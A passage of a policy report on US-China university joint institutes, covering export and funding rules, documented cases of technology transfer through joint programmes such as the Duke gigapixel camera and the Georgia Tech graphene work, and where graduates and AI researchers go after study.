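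A successor could use the same route. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two bills' provisions on Asia.

A House discussion draft of 13 May 2026, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), would bar researchers from using any federal award to collaborate with organisations on 14 named government lists, or on any similar list that the president or certain cabinet members designate. The draft leaves the sponsor's name and bill number blank. Its definition of collaboration includes joint institutes, co-authorship, shared data and visiting posts. It is narrower than the SAFE Research Act because it has no five-year look-back and covers only activity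 under the federal award, so a professor could still write a privately funded paper with a listed partner. Agencies could grant waivers, but would have to explain them to Congress within 30 days. The draft would change little for a joint institute with an unlisted host, but for one with a listed host it would extend the Pentagon and NSF bans to every federal funder.

### Gifts and the science agreement

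Disclosure rules don't forbid anything by themselves. Section 117 of the Higher Education Act requires American universities to file reports twice a year on gifts from and contracts with any foreign source that total $250,000 or more in a calendar year. The NSF's threshold is $50,000 for money from China and a few other countries. In March 2025 the House passed the DETERRENT Act, which would cut the general threshold to $50,000 and require universities to report any amount from countries of concern. The Senate had not acted on it by the end of that year.

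The Select Committee took its $680 million figure from these disclosures. Enforcement is becoming more aggressive. CBS News' *Universities receive millions in funding from foreign entities* (2026) reports a State Department crackdown on universities that take money from organisations on government watch lists.

The United States and China also have a science and technology agreement, first signed in 1979, which they renewed on 13 December 2024 for five years in a much narrower form. It now covers basic research between government agencies, with new terms on researcher safety and data exchange. It excludes critical and emerging technologies, a category that in American usage includes AI. This exclusion does not make AI safety research at a joint institute unlawful, because universities never needed the agreement to work together. But it leaves the institute with no official framework to cite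 when a funder or congressional committee asks it to justify the research.

### What China forbids

China's Export Control Law of 2020 requires licences to export dual-use goods, technology and services. Like the American rules, it can apply within the country's borders, because it covers Chinese citizens and organisations that give controlled items to foreigners. A Chinese engineer at a joint institute could break it by briefing a foreign dean on controlled technology without a licence. A separate catalogue lists technologies whose export is banned or requires permission. In 2020 the government added some AI technologies to it, including personalised recommendation and speech technology. A method for testing models does not obviously fall under these entries, but a Chinese partner would probably ask officials before sending one abroad.

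China's data rules are looser for academics than their reputation suggests. Since March 2024, data from academic cooperation can leave China without a security review if it contains no personal information and no "important data", meaning data whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public health. Under the same rules, data counts as important only if the authorities have said so. Medical records or mapping data would be much harder to export than a set of examination questions. China's Data Security Law also forbids organisations to hand data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without approval. A home university under investigation in the United States might therefore be unable to get the institute's records from its Chinese partner.

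China's state secrets law covers more than military documents. A revision in force since May 2024 also protects "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could harm an agency's work if disclosed. People with access to state secrets need permission to leave the country, and sometimes have to wait before they can leave after changing jobs. A foreign partner may not know which colleagues these restrictions apply to.

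*The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States because they feared the travelers would give away secrets or be arrested. The report relied on unnamed sources and described guidance, not a published rule. Staff at Chinese state universities already generally need approval for work trips abroad. These limits make a laboratory inside China more useful to a foreign team, because the foreigners can travel to colleagues who cannot easily travel to them.

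### A worked example

Suppose computer scientists at an American university and at a joint institute build a test of whether an AI model can break into computer networks. The institute is a college of its Chinese host university. The team wants to share a paper, unpublished test tasks, a model's weights and some computing power. The table shows how American export rules apply to each if no federal money is involved.

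| What the team shares | Unlisted host | Host on the Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Published paper | No licence | No licence |
| Unpublished test set | Usually no licence | Licence |
| Closed model weights | Usually no licence | Licence |
| Open model weights | No licence | No licence |
| Advanced chips shipped to China | Licence, case by case for some chips | Licence, probably refused |
| Remote use of a cluster in the US | Usually no licence | No licence for computing alone |

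The paper is the easy case, because coauthors can exchange drafts as they write, provided they intend to publish the contents. If the host is listed, whether the joint work is allowed depends on who funds it. A Pentagon grant could not pay for it, and under the new policy neither could an NSF grant. A private foundation's grant could, even if the American author held an NSF grant for something else, but an author with an NSF grant could not accept a post at the host or research money from it. If the host were on the Section 1286 list but not on the Entity List, the funding bans would apply, but the export rules would be the same as for an unlisted host.

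The test set is a harder case because the team has decided to keep it secret. If it consists of puzzles on invented networks, it probably falls under no specific control and can go to an unlisted host. If it includes working tools for breaking into computers, some of those may need a licence, although the rules make exceptions for people who report and fix security holes. A listed host could not receive any of the test set without a licence. The partners could publish the method with a few sample tasks and let each side write its own secret set, but they could never be sure that the two sets were equally hard.

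Chinese law also restricts what the institute can send to the United States. Rules from 2021 forbid giving details of undisclosed software flaws to anyone abroad except the software's maker. If the institute's students found a new flaw in a common web server and built a task around it, they could not send the task to the test's American co-authors in California. Using invented networks would solve this problem too.

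The model's owner would probably decide whether the weights could go to China before any government did. An American company that lends an unreleased model to a university is unlikely to let a copy go there, even if export rules allowed it. This isn't a problem for open models, which the institute can download as easily as the home university can. The team could therefore do much of its work on open models, though it would learn less about the most capable ones.

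The rules for the cluster depend on whether the hardware is sent to the institute. Sending a server with advanced chips there requires a licence, whether or not the institute is listed. If the institute's researchers instead log in to a machine in California, no chips are exported, so the November 2026 rule does not appear to apply. The university would still have to stop a listed host's staff from downloading controlled software or reading unpublished technical files. If the NSF had paid for the work on the machine, giving those staff a project account would look like the collaboration its policy forbids. The Pentagon's ban also stops its grant holders from using the listed host's computers.

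Legally, then, a team with an unlisted host can do nearly everything except ship advanced chips. Many universities would allow much less. The University of Illinois tells its researchers to use "extreme caution" even with informal ties to institutions on the Section 1286 list. After a Pentagon audit in 2026, some universities also ended ties with organisations that were not on the list, according to *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026).

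Universities have practical reasons to be cautious. Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026) points to the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover up to three times its losses from a grant holder who knowingly makes false statements to get federal money. One undeclared post at a listed university could therefore cost far more than the grant. The lists can also change before a research project ends. A university that signed a three-year agreement with Fudan in 2025 would have had a listed partner by July 2026. A cautious compliance office might allow researchers to share published papers and open models but not secret test sets or logins, without applying to the Commerce Department for a licence that it might well have received.

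## What technology has passed through joint institutes?

The best-documented transfers through joint institutes concern lasers and high-resolution cameras. In both cases, a professor from an American university gained experience on Pentagon grants and took it to China, where a company turned it into products. No known ruling has found either transfer illegal. The evidence about AI is thinner, and the thousands of joint papers that American lawmakers cite came mostly from ordinary collaborations between professors, not from joint institutes.

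### Seven routes

Contact between researchers is not yet technology transfer, and what would prove that the recipient gained something depends on how the know-how travelled.

| Route | What would show that the recipient gained something |
|---|---|
| Teaching | Course content that Chinese universities and textbooks lacked |
| Joint papers | A method the Chinese authors could not have worked out alone, or saw well before publication |
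| Posts on both sides | The professor's Chinese laboratory starts doing what only the home laboratory could do |
| Visits to home laboratories | A visitor repeats unpublished techniques after returning to China |
| Shared equipment | Use of instruments the partner could not buy or build |
| Patents | Chinese rights over inventions that rest on work at the home university |
| Start-ups | A product that Chinese buyers previously had to import |

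Nearly every joint institute teaches, but it is hard to prove that teaching has transferred technology. *CCP on the Quad* (2024), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes nine Georgia Tech professors who taught at the university's Shenzhen institute between 2018 and 2024. Together they managed over 140 federal grants, at least 65 of which were active while they taught there. One taught signal processing, which is used in both phones and radar, while finishing a project on the same subject for the US Air Force. Professors usually teach what they research, so the overlap doesn't show that he taught anything beyond the textbooks.

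Transfer is easier to trace when researchers hold posts on both sides. At least one NYU professor at the joint physics institute in Shanghai received over one million yuan for quantum computing research from the Thousand Talents Program, a Chinese state scheme for recruiting scientists. Staff of the House Select Committee on the CCP write that the research "directly advanced" work at an East China Normal University laboratory, but they do not explain what new capability, if any, the laboratory gained.

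In 2025 the House Committee on Education and Workforce told Duke that Duke Kunshan students gain access to federally funded research when they spend time in North Carolina. Its letter gives no example of a student who took anything home. The best-known allegation of that kind at Duke predates the Kunshan campus. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes the case of Ruopeng Liu, a Chinese doctoral student in a Duke laboratory that used Air Force money to build a prototype "invisibility cloak", which deflected microwaves. Liu encouraged the laboratory to work with a Chinese laboratory and allegedly passed unpublished research to the Chinese side. He was an ordinary doctoral student, so the alleged transfer did not depend on a joint institute.

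Shared equipment can benefit either side. The Tsinghua–Berkeley institute sought contracts in 2017, 2019 and 2020 with a supercomputing centre in Guangzhou, whose main machine came from a Chinese military university. The contracts could have given the American partner access to Chinese hardware, though the centre had been on the Entity List since 2015.

### What the paper counts measure

Republican majority staff wrote the three reports on which most of the debate relies. The reports are partly arguments for legislation, and *Fox in the Henhouse* has a bill attached. They contain a good deal of evidence from documents that the universities handed over and Chinese-language sources that few outsiders had examined, but they are not the findings of a court or scientific panel.

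*CCP on the Quad* identified 8,829 papers from 2014 to 2024 that acknowledged Pentagon funding and had at least one author at a Chinese institution, and another 185 with funding from American intelligence agencies. Similar searches found over 30,000 papers with NSF funding and over 70,000 for the whole federal government. In 2025 the committee's staff sometimes called the 8,800 papers government-funded and sometimes, more precisely, Pentagon-funded.

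The staff also sorted the papers into 16 "strategic technologies". The 16 totals add up to 8,829, the full number of papers, so every paper was placed in a strategic field. Biology and biotechnology has 1,759 papers, AI and autonomy 695 (about 8 per cent), renewable energy 224, and hypersonics, which covers very fast missiles, 17. The categories are so broad that we can infer little about a paper's military value from its category.

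*Fox in the Henhouse* covers June 2023 to June 2025, so it overlaps with the earlier count. Committee staff found about 1,400 papers with Pentagon support and Chinese co-authors, linked to over 300 grants. Over 700 of the papers had a co-author from what the staff call China's defence research and industrial base. A week later the committee's press release, *In New Report, Moolenaar and Walberg Identify More University Partnerships* (2025), put the number of papers with such co-authors at about 800 and the funding at more than $2.5 billion. A grant usually supports many papers, so the amount spent on the shared work was probably much smaller.

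The defence base is defined broadly here, which matters a great deal. It includes weapons makers, military universities and every university that China's defence-industry agency helps to supervise. There are about 60 of these supervised universities, including Tsinghua and Peking, the country's two most prestigious, so a Peking University mathematician would count as defence-linked. Some partners are much more worrying. The Naval Criminal Investigative Service studied some 5,000 papers from 2019 to 2024 and found 85 collaborations with China's main nuclear weapons complex.

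Most of these papers have nothing to do with joint institutes. The searches included any paper with a co-author at a Chinese institution, and the staff discuss the papers as individual research partnerships, separately from the institutes. The staff do not give the institutes' share of the papers, but it is probably small, since most institutes mainly teach.

COGR, an association of American research universities, has reported two objections to counts of this kind. A shared paper does not show how closely its authors worked together, or even whether they collaborated. The listed affiliations may also be newer than the research, so a student who did all the work in Texas and then took a job in Beijing can appear as a Chinese co-author.

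The committee's staff respond to the argument from publication by pointing to know-how that papers leave out. A paper on growing a crystal may omit a dozen small adjustments without which the crystal fails. Co-authors also see results months before their rivals. A count of papers measures neither benefit, so it cannot show how much the Chinese author learned.

Evidence from the Chinese side would be more useful, and the staff have one example. They obtained documents attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a government body, that praise a 12-year partnership between a Chinese institution and an American professor who had worked on Pentagon-funded research. According to the documents, the partnership helped China develop materials for advanced weapons and "continuously narrow the technology gap with more advanced countries". Chinese institutions have reason to flatter a foreign partner,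 but this is still a direct claim that China benefited. The example concerns an individual's partnership, not a joint institute.

### Georgia Tech and the graphene semiconductor

In January 2024 researchers at Georgia Tech and Tianjin University reported in *Nature* the first working semiconductor made from graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Ordinary graphene conducts electricity all the time, so it cannot act as the on-off switch that a computer chip needs. The team grew a form on silicon carbide that can be switched on and off.

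That May, the House Committee on Education and Workforce (2024) and the leading Republicans on two other committees wrote to Georgia Tech's president. They objected that the Georgia Tech Research Institute, which the Pentagon helps to fund, had supported the work, and that the partner was on the Entity List. A Georgia Tech professor directed the Tianjin research centre where the work took place. The centre had set up one joint laboratory with Bright Stone, a company whose subsidiary supplies the Chinese army, and another with Beijing 718 Yousheng Electronics, which had made at least 490 bids to military bodies. Bright Stone's website described the *Nature* result as a project of its joint laboratory.

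*CCP on the Quad* gives the chronology. The professor had received over $5 million in federal funding over the decades. In 2014 he reported that a three-year Pentagon grant had produced several of the most important experimental results on graphene so far. The next year he and a former junior colleague began setting up the Tianjin centre to work on the same technology, and it formally opened in 2018. According to the *Nature* paper, most of the work took place there. The NSF also helped with a 2016 grant funded jointly with China's science ministry, so the American government was knowingly paying for part of the cooperation at that time.

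Georgia Tech has publicly said that its work in Shenzhen was education, not research, but this does not answer the charge, because the graphene centre was a separate venture in Tianjin. The better defence is that the graphene work was open and apparently lawful, and the committee's staff acknowledge that the exemption for fundamental research covers listed partners. The lawmakers wrote that the partnership "raises questions" about compliance with the list, but they did not name any controlled item that Georgia Tech had sent.

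Vigilante (2025), in *Why the U.S. China Hawks Are Hurting the U.S.*, argues that the committee made matters worse. He writes that the two universities owned the intellectual property jointly, that Chinese venture capital firms invested several hundred million dollars in it, and that China was left with exclusive control when Georgia Tech cut its ties. That last claim probably goes too far, since leaving a partnership does not normally cancel a share in a patent. But Georgia Tech did lose access to the laboratory where most of the work took place, and the committee's own argument about unwritten skill implies that this was a real loss.

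Tianjin probably gained skill earlier than it otherwise would have, since a leading expert set up its laboratory and ran it for years. The benefit to the Chinese army is much less certain. The lawmakers wrote that the technology "may have applications" in quantum computing, which would in turn power autonomous weapons. Vigilante expects graphene devices to be at least 100 times faster than silicon, while a newspaper headline that the lawmakers cite put the gain at ten times. A laboratory result needs much more development before it can be used in a weapon, and none of the accounts describes a military product that uses the technology.

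### The Duke camera

In 2012 Duke researchers led by David Brady, an engineering professor, combined many small cameras into one that took images of a billion pixels or more. The House Committee on Education and Workforce wrote in a May 2025 letter that the Pentagon had paid $25 million for the work, which it wanted for military surveillance. According to the letter, Brady moved to China in 2016, after the United States rejected the technology, and joined Duke Kunshan. He took 500,000 yuan from a provincial talent programme and renamed his American start-up Aqueti China. In 2017 a laboratory opened at Duke Kunshan, with support from the local government and Chinese investors, to refine and mass-produce the cameras. The committee says that China's surveillance system now uses the cameras, including in Tiananmen Square.

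Duke and Brady had answered many of these points seven years earlier, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported the story. In The Duke Chronicle's *Duke professor takes his 'supercamera' manufacturing to China* (2018), Brady said the original work was unclassified basic research. He needed to make cameras in volume for broadcasters and had looked for partners in Japan and Taiwan as well as China. He also said the camera made in China was not the one he had developed under the grant. Michael Schoenfeld, a Duke vice president, said the university had obtained the necessary approvals. It had told DARPA, the Pentagon agency behind the grant, and had asked the State Department for a "commodity jurisdiction", a ruling on whether the weapons rules apply to an item.

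Brady's point about the two cameras is weaker than it sounds, because a new camera could still depend on what the team had learned from Pentagon-funded research. In Duke University's *New Duke Kunshan lab to develop the next generation of gigapixel cameras*, Brady linked the laboratory to the years of research at Duke that had produced a three-gigapixel prototype. The Kunshan laboratory was to make such cameras affordable.

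Brady told The Duke Chronicle that the company sold to distributors, not directly to the government, and that the cameras were not part of a connected "Big Brother" project. But he also said that the distributors supplied local governments and that the Kunshan police had installed some of the cameras in public places. He thought it neither possible nor appropriate for companies to control how customers use their products. He gave road safety as one legitimate use, saying that about 700 people a day died in Chinese traffic.

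This is the clearest case of a joint university helping to move a technology from an American laboratory to a Chinese factory. Local officials supported the laboratory, the researcher came with the technology, and the police used the product. It is less clear how far ahead the technology put China, which already had large camera makers. The evidence also points to use by the police, not the armed forces. The expertise did not leave America for good, as Brady was running a camera laboratory in Tucson by 2025, according to the University of Arizona's *Pushing the Limits of Imaging* (2025).

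### Berkeley's institute in Shenzhen

The Tsinghua–Berkeley Shenzhen Institute openly aimed to turn research into products, and its most important technology transfer was through a company, Berxel. According to *CCP on the Quad*, until 2014 a Berkeley professor held a Pentagon fellowship worth up to $3 million and used it to study lasers that shine straight up from the surface of a chip. Data centres use these lasers to send signals, and phones can use them to scan faces. The professor co-founded the institute in 2015, and in 2017 the institute announced "new breakthroughs" in the lasers. In 2018 the professor went on leave from Berkeley and set up Berxel in China to make them, then resigned from Berkeley in 2020.

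The team first filed patents through the University of California, in 2018 and 2019, and Berxel filed numerous patents of its own between 2022 and 2024. Fourteen Chinese investors put money into the company between 2019 and 2021. Chinese media credited Berxel with breaking a "long-standing foreign technology monopoly". If that is roughly right, Chinese buyers could now get at home what they previously had to get from abroad, which meets the test for a start-up.

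The staff have weaker evidence for the institute's part in this. They write that the professor's position there "likely" gave access to Chinese investors, but a Berkeley professor with a chair at Tsinghua could probably have found investors without a joint institute. The staff also infer military use. They cite a paper, written by institute researchers and a defence-oriented laboratory, that mentions military uses of such lasers, but they do not identify a sale by Berxel to the army.

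The other part of the case is that the institute's researchers published with the "Seven Sons of National Defence", seven universities that answer to the ministry overseeing China's defence industry. The staff's table adds up to 317 papers, although a paper with authors from two of the seven would count twice. One paper was about infrared target detection, and another about a network of underwater sensors. But a paper by a Tsinghua student in Shenzhen and an engineer in Harbin may have involved nobody from Berkeley. Such a paper would show that the institute was part of China's ordinary research world, in which the defence universities are large and prominent, but not that American knowledge had reached them.

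Cases with a named American link are fewer but more serious. Fourteen Berkeley professors worked on federal grants worth more than $18.5 million while they taught at the institute. One of them, who had $1.2 million from DARPA, worked on fast, insect-sized robots with a professor at Beihang, one of the Seven Sons. The staff see clear military uses for these robots. Even in this case, the American and Chinese researchers may each have learned something, and the report does not establish who contributed what.

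Berkeley's recorded replies were mostly about its legal position. It argued that American disclosure rules did not cover gifts to the institute, because the institute was a separate legal entity. It also pointed out that the University of California had suspended all projects with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, in July 2019. The institute's researchers nevertheless published with Huawei dozens of times from 2018, mostly after 2021. For a university worried about technology transfer, the most important lesson may be that the suspension seems not to have bound the institute's researchers, even though Berkeley held half of the institute.

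### The students at Camp Grayling

The House Select Committee on the CCP also cites five Chinese nationals linked to Michigan's joint institute or to Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Its staff write that the authorities charged the five with using drones to spy on Camp Grayling, a military training site in Michigan, but the federal complaint of October 2024 did not contain that charge. Prosecutors accused them of conspiracy, making false statements to investigators and destroying records. A soldier had come across the five near military vehicles at night during an exercise in August 2023. According to the complaint, they misled investigators about the trip and agreed to delete photographs from their phones.

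These charges are unproven, and none concerns technology transfer. The case has some bearing on security because the exchange programme brought the students to Michigan. But Chinese students can reach Michigan without a joint institute, and lawmakers were still worried about the university months after it announced the institute's closure. In June 2025, Moolenaar, Walberg and Babin (2025) wrote again about its "research security challenges" with China.

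### What courts and regulators have found

The closest case to a proven theft through a joint institute involves Georgia Tech's partner, Tianjin University, but not the partnership itself. In 2020 a federal judge convicted Hao Zhang, a professor at the university, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets from American companies. The secrets were designs for filters that pick out radio signals in phones. That December the Commerce Department added the university to its Entity List, a decision based on the department's judgement of risk, which required no trial.

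Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, is the best-known American professor convicted over work in China. He held the same type of Pentagon fellowship as the Berkeley and Georgia Tech professors in the laser and graphene cases. But the jury convicted him of lying to federal agents and of tax offences, and did not have to decide whether China had gained any technology. The breaches that universities with joint institutes have admitted also concern paperwork. Berkeley, for example, acknowledged that it was late to report gifts and contracts from Tsinghua's American foundation.

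Later official statements often repeat the House committee's evidence without adding to it. The Senate HELP Committee (2026) cited "ample evidence" of the dangers in a May 2026 letter to Georgia Tech, but it took that evidence from the House reports, including the documents attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The Pentagon may eventually provide more independent evidence. According to New Kerala, an Indian news site, Under Secretary Emil Michael has ordered assessments of the damage from the collaborations that the House committee found. The order came after more than a decade of joint papers, which suggests that the Pentagon had not systematically measured the damage before.

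### The evidence about AI

The most important transfer of AI expertise in the committee's reports happened through researchers changing jobs, not through a joint institute. A computer scientist who taught at UCLA from 2002 to 2020 received at least $30 million in federal grants, then moved to China and founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The institute has hired more than 30 scientists trained at leading American and British universities, many of them from his old laboratory. UCLA said that he took unpaid leave in November 2020 and had held no outside research funding through the university since then. Before the move, he had co-founded an AI company in Los Angeles, which soon shifted to China and raised more than $60 million from Chinese state-owned firms.

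The evidence of AI transfer through the Tsinghua–Berkeley institute consists mainly of contacts with companies. Its researchers worked with Huawei's AI laboratory and published dozens of papers with Tencent, the internet company. One Berkeley AI professor with Pentagon funding did research with Tencent and with a robotics company that the US government later blacklisted. The institute's technology transfer office signed its first contract with Visbody, which uses deep learning to build 3D models of the human body. Visbody's website advertises a system for monitoring soldiers' health that the company sells to China's Armed Police. The contract is a documented link between a joint institute and a supplier of the security forces, but the staff do not identify which technology, if any, came from Berkeley.

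The institute's building also housed the centre that runs Supermind, a platform that uses AI to search research databases for foreign experts China might recruit. Shenzhen's government paid most of its $280 million cost. Supermind could help China acquire technology by hiring people, but there is no sign that Berkeley's researchers built it.

For Duke Kunshan, the House Committee on Education and Workforce cites papers with authors from Huawei, Tencent and Lenovo, whom it calls "defense scientists". Most of the AI papers are about speech processing, such as recognising a speaker's voice or the language being spoken. Those methods are useful for phone assistants and wiretapping. The papers appeared in open conference proceedings, in a field where Chinese companies were already strong.

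None of these examples involves the training methods or unpublished weights of a leading American AI model. A few touch on topics that AI safety researchers would recognise. At a robotics conference that Georgia Tech co-organised in Shenzhen in 2019, researchers from a Chinese military university presented work on protecting AI systems from adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. In that case, the Chinese military researchers were sharing their own results. One of the papers that the committee cited against Duke Kunshan is a survey of interpretable reinforcement learning, which aims to make the decisions of systems that learn by trial and error understandable to people. A survey mostly summarises published work, so Huawei could have learned much the same from the existing literature.

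## Where do the students and researchers go?

Chinese students who finish a bachelor's degree at a well-known joint institute usually go straight abroad, most of them for a master's. Students who take a master's or doctorate there usually stay and work in China. The institutes' careers offices publish these figures partly to attract applicants. The figures cover at most the first year after graduation, but the political argument is about what graduates do over the following decade.

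### First destinations

The table draws on figures from the UM-SJTU Joint Institute (Michigan's former venture with Shanghai Jiao Tong University), Duke Kunshan University's *Undergraduate Career Report* (2025), NYU Shanghai's *Life Beyond the New Bund* and the University of Nottingham Ningbo China's *Careers and Employability Annual Report*.

| Bachelor's class | Graduates counted | Further study | Work | Main country of study |
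|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan–Shanghai Jiao Tong, 2023 | 289 | 90% | at most 10% | US |
| Duke Kunshan, 2024 | 208, Chinese only | 92% | 3% | US (91% of those studying) |
| NYU Shanghai, 2025 | 399, all nationalities | 59% | 27% | US (77%) |
| Nottingham Ningbo, 2025 | Mainland Chinese only | 87% | 7.5% | UK (44%) |

The four careers offices counted differently. The Michigan institute's staff counted the graduate school places that students held in mid-June, two months before they graduated, so some students may never have taken up their places. NYU Shanghai traced 95 per cent of its class through surveys and outside sources, and included its 168 foreign graduates. Including them probably lowers its share in further study, because foreigners at Duke Kunshan were much less likely than their Chinese classmates to go on studying. The University of Nottingham Ningbo China surveyed only students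 who had entered through the national exam, and had answers from all 1,597 of them in the class of 2024, according to its *2023/24 Careers and Employability Report*.

Very few of the Chinese graduates continue their studies on the mainland. Of the 192 Duke Kunshan graduates who went on to study, 175 chose the United States, including 61 who went to Duke. The university counts five as staying in China, but three of them went to Hong Kong and the other two started doctorates at Westlake University in Hangzhou. More than 80 per cent of the UM-SJTU Joint Institute's classes of 2010 to 2018 went to graduate school, and 95 per cent of those went to the United States, according to its *Job Placement of JI Students*. Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool, which is much larger, has a similar pattern. Its *2025届国内统招本科毕业生就业质量报告* (2026) puts 86 per cent of 3,929 mainland graduates in further study, including 129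 from the university's school of AI and advanced computing, and 7 per cent in work.

The universities' lists of employers are a limited guide to where graduates work. Duke Kunshan's list for its 2024 Chinese graduates includes ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but does not mark its offer as accepted. Only seven of the 208 took jobs, with employers such as a study-abroad agency, a public relations firm and a logistics company. At NYU Shanghai, about five graduates, or 5 per cent of those in work in 2025, had jobs in AI or robotics. Its graduates also joined Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, and a Tsinghua centre for industrial AI in Wuxi. Only 12 per cent of the class was in mainland China, although 58 per cent was Chinese.

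By contrast, Nottingham Ningbo's postgraduates mostly stayed in China. About 85 per cent of its mainland master's graduates went straight to work, mostly in education, finance and manufacturing, and only 1.2 per cent took a job overseas. Among its mainland doctoral graduates, 70.5 per cent joined universities and 3.9 per cent took academic posts abroad. If other joint institutes are similar, a graduate school such as Monash's in Suzhou supplies China with skilled people much more directly than an undergraduate campus does.

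Few of these figures cover defence work. Nottingham Ningbo lists Beihang, one of the Seven Sons of National Defence, among the employers of its graduates from outside the mainland, but doesn't give their number or subjects. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *上海交通大学 2023 年就业质量报告* (2024) records that 390 graduates from across the university joined defence-technology organisations or the armed forces that year. At the Michigan institute, 259 of the 289 undergraduates had graduate school places, so at most 30 of them could have been among the 390.

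### Where AI researchers end up

Studies of AI talent trace the careers of people who have already succeeded. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) uses a sample of 675 researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had a first degree from China and worked in the United States. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere.

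The ten who moved to China have been unusually influential. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at technology firms and five became professors at top universities. Yang Zhilin, one of the founders, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and set up Moonshot AI in Beijing in 2023. Many American start-ups now build on its openly released Kimi models.

In June 2026 Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, published a study of the 356 people who wrote seven papers from DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies. Johnston and Zegart could establish where 271 of these researchers had worked or studied. Of those, 145 (53.5 per cent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3 per cent ended up in China. Most of the 80 with an American affiliation are also now in China, and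 on average other researchers have cited them more than the rest of the group.

The two findings are compatible because the samples differ. Sheehan and Zhuang began with people who were working in America in 2019, many of them already settled. Johnston and Zegart began with people who wrote papers for a company in China, so their sample was bound to include many returners and few people who had settled in California. Neither percentage is the chance that a Chinese student who goes to America will come home.

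Length of stay may explain some of the gap. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, an earlier study of 223 DeepSeek authors, Johnston and Zegart found that 24 per cent had American ties and that 63 per cent of those had spent just one year in the United States. But most of the 13 authors in the newer study who had spent at least five years in the United States also returned. Thirteen people, all connected to one Chinese company, are too few to show that long stays make no difference.

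Neither study tracks graduates of joint institutes separately. Duke Kunshan's first undergraduates finished in 2022, too late for the 2019 sample. The DeepSeek study relies on recorded affiliations, so an author who had published only from a campus in Kunshan or Suzhou would probably count as someone who had never left China. More than half of DeepSeek's authors apparently needed no foreign training, which limits how much the United States could slow companies like DeepSeek by closing the institutes.

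### Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing

Microsoft Research Asia, which Microsoft opened in Beijing in 1998, has probably done more for Chinese AI than any joint institute. The Asia Business Daily's *"Stop Brain Drain" MS Withdraws AI Research Center in China* calls it a "star incubator" for the country's technology companies and lists a chief technology officer of Alibaba among the lab's alumni. It is not a joint institute, because Microsoft owns and runs it alone. It works closely with universities but awards no degrees of its own.

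The laboratory hired good researchers and let them work on hard problems together for years. In 2015 four of them published residual networks, a design that lets engineers train much deeper neural networks and that nearly all large AI models still use. The paper was public within weeks, but the researchers kept the skills behind it, such as knowing which experiments to run and which failures to ignore. Of the four, Jian Sun later became chief scientist of Megvii, a Chinese computer vision company, and Kaiming He went to Facebook's AI laboratory in California, so both China and the United States gained from the team.

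At joint institutes, the most serious transfers of skill through joint research took place in doctoral programmes and in laboratories like the Tsinghua–Berkeley institute. A bachelor's student in Kunshan gains much less skill this way.

When relations worsened, Microsoft could also offer its staff jobs in another country, an option that a university partner lacks. In June 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that the company was seeking visas to move 20 to 40 of its top AI researchers to Vancouver, according to JW Insights' *Microsoft plans to move top AI experts from China to Canada*. The Asia Business Daily reported that some researchers had turned down Chinese internet companies and applied for Canadian visas. In 2024 Microsoft made a similar offer to 700 or 800 cloud and machine learning staff, according to the market research firm TrendForce. The closest a foreign university can come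 is to admit its Chinese graduates to its home campus, as Duke did with those 61.

### A gain or a delayed loss?

Sheehan and Zhuang see the Chinese researchers in America as one of the country's greatest strengths in AI. On that view, a joint institute is a way to recruit talent, with the Chinese side paying for most of the campus, families paying the fees, and American universities and companies getting the best graduates. Congressional critics expect the same students to learn in American laboratories, under the deemed-export rules that apply to any Chinese student there, and then go home. Johnston and Zegart also regard those who return as a loss, but they would try to keep more of them, while many of the critics would admit fewer.

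The most important figure is the share of joint-institute graduates still abroad five or ten years later. The best-known statistic, which Sheehan and Zhuang give, is that about 90 per cent of Chinese students who took American doctorates have historically stayed for the long term. It is misleading here because few graduates of Duke Kunshan or NYU Shanghai start doctorates. Only 20 of the 192 Chinese students who went on to further study from Duke Kunshan in 2024 did so, as did 21 of 214 from NYU Shanghai a year later, counting law degrees. Nearly everyone else was taking a master's, often lasting one or two years, and then needed an employer willing to sponsor a visa. Of Duke Kunshan's 175, America would keep about 158 if 90 per cent stayed, but only about 53 if 30 per cent did. In the second case, China would have gained well over 100 people with American training from one small class.

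Joint institutes could use their alumni offices to survey graduates about their current country and employer. ShanghaiTech University's *Survey tracks strong outcomes for Class of 2020 graduates* (2026) reported on a follow-up of 336 people six years after they graduated, of whom 281 replied.

The important number is how many people the institutes send abroad who would not otherwise have gone. A second comparison with ShanghaiTech, a Chinese university with no foreign partner, helps in estimating it. Of ShanghaiTech's graduates who continued studying, 64.3 per cent did so on the mainland, compared with 6.9 per cent at Nottingham Ningbo. Nottingham Ningbo surely causes some of that difference, since it teaches in English and prepares students for foreign applications. But families who pay its fees usually already plan on a foreign master's, and many would have sent their children abroad at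 eighteen if it did not exist.

Even a complete count of returners would not show what they do after they return. Someone who comes back to sell insurance matters less to either government than an AI founder like Yang Zhilin. Returners from a few elite doctoral programmes may account for most of the effect on AI. If so, policymakers would learn little from the average stay rate of joint-institute graduates.

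### Visas and recruitment in 2025 and 2026

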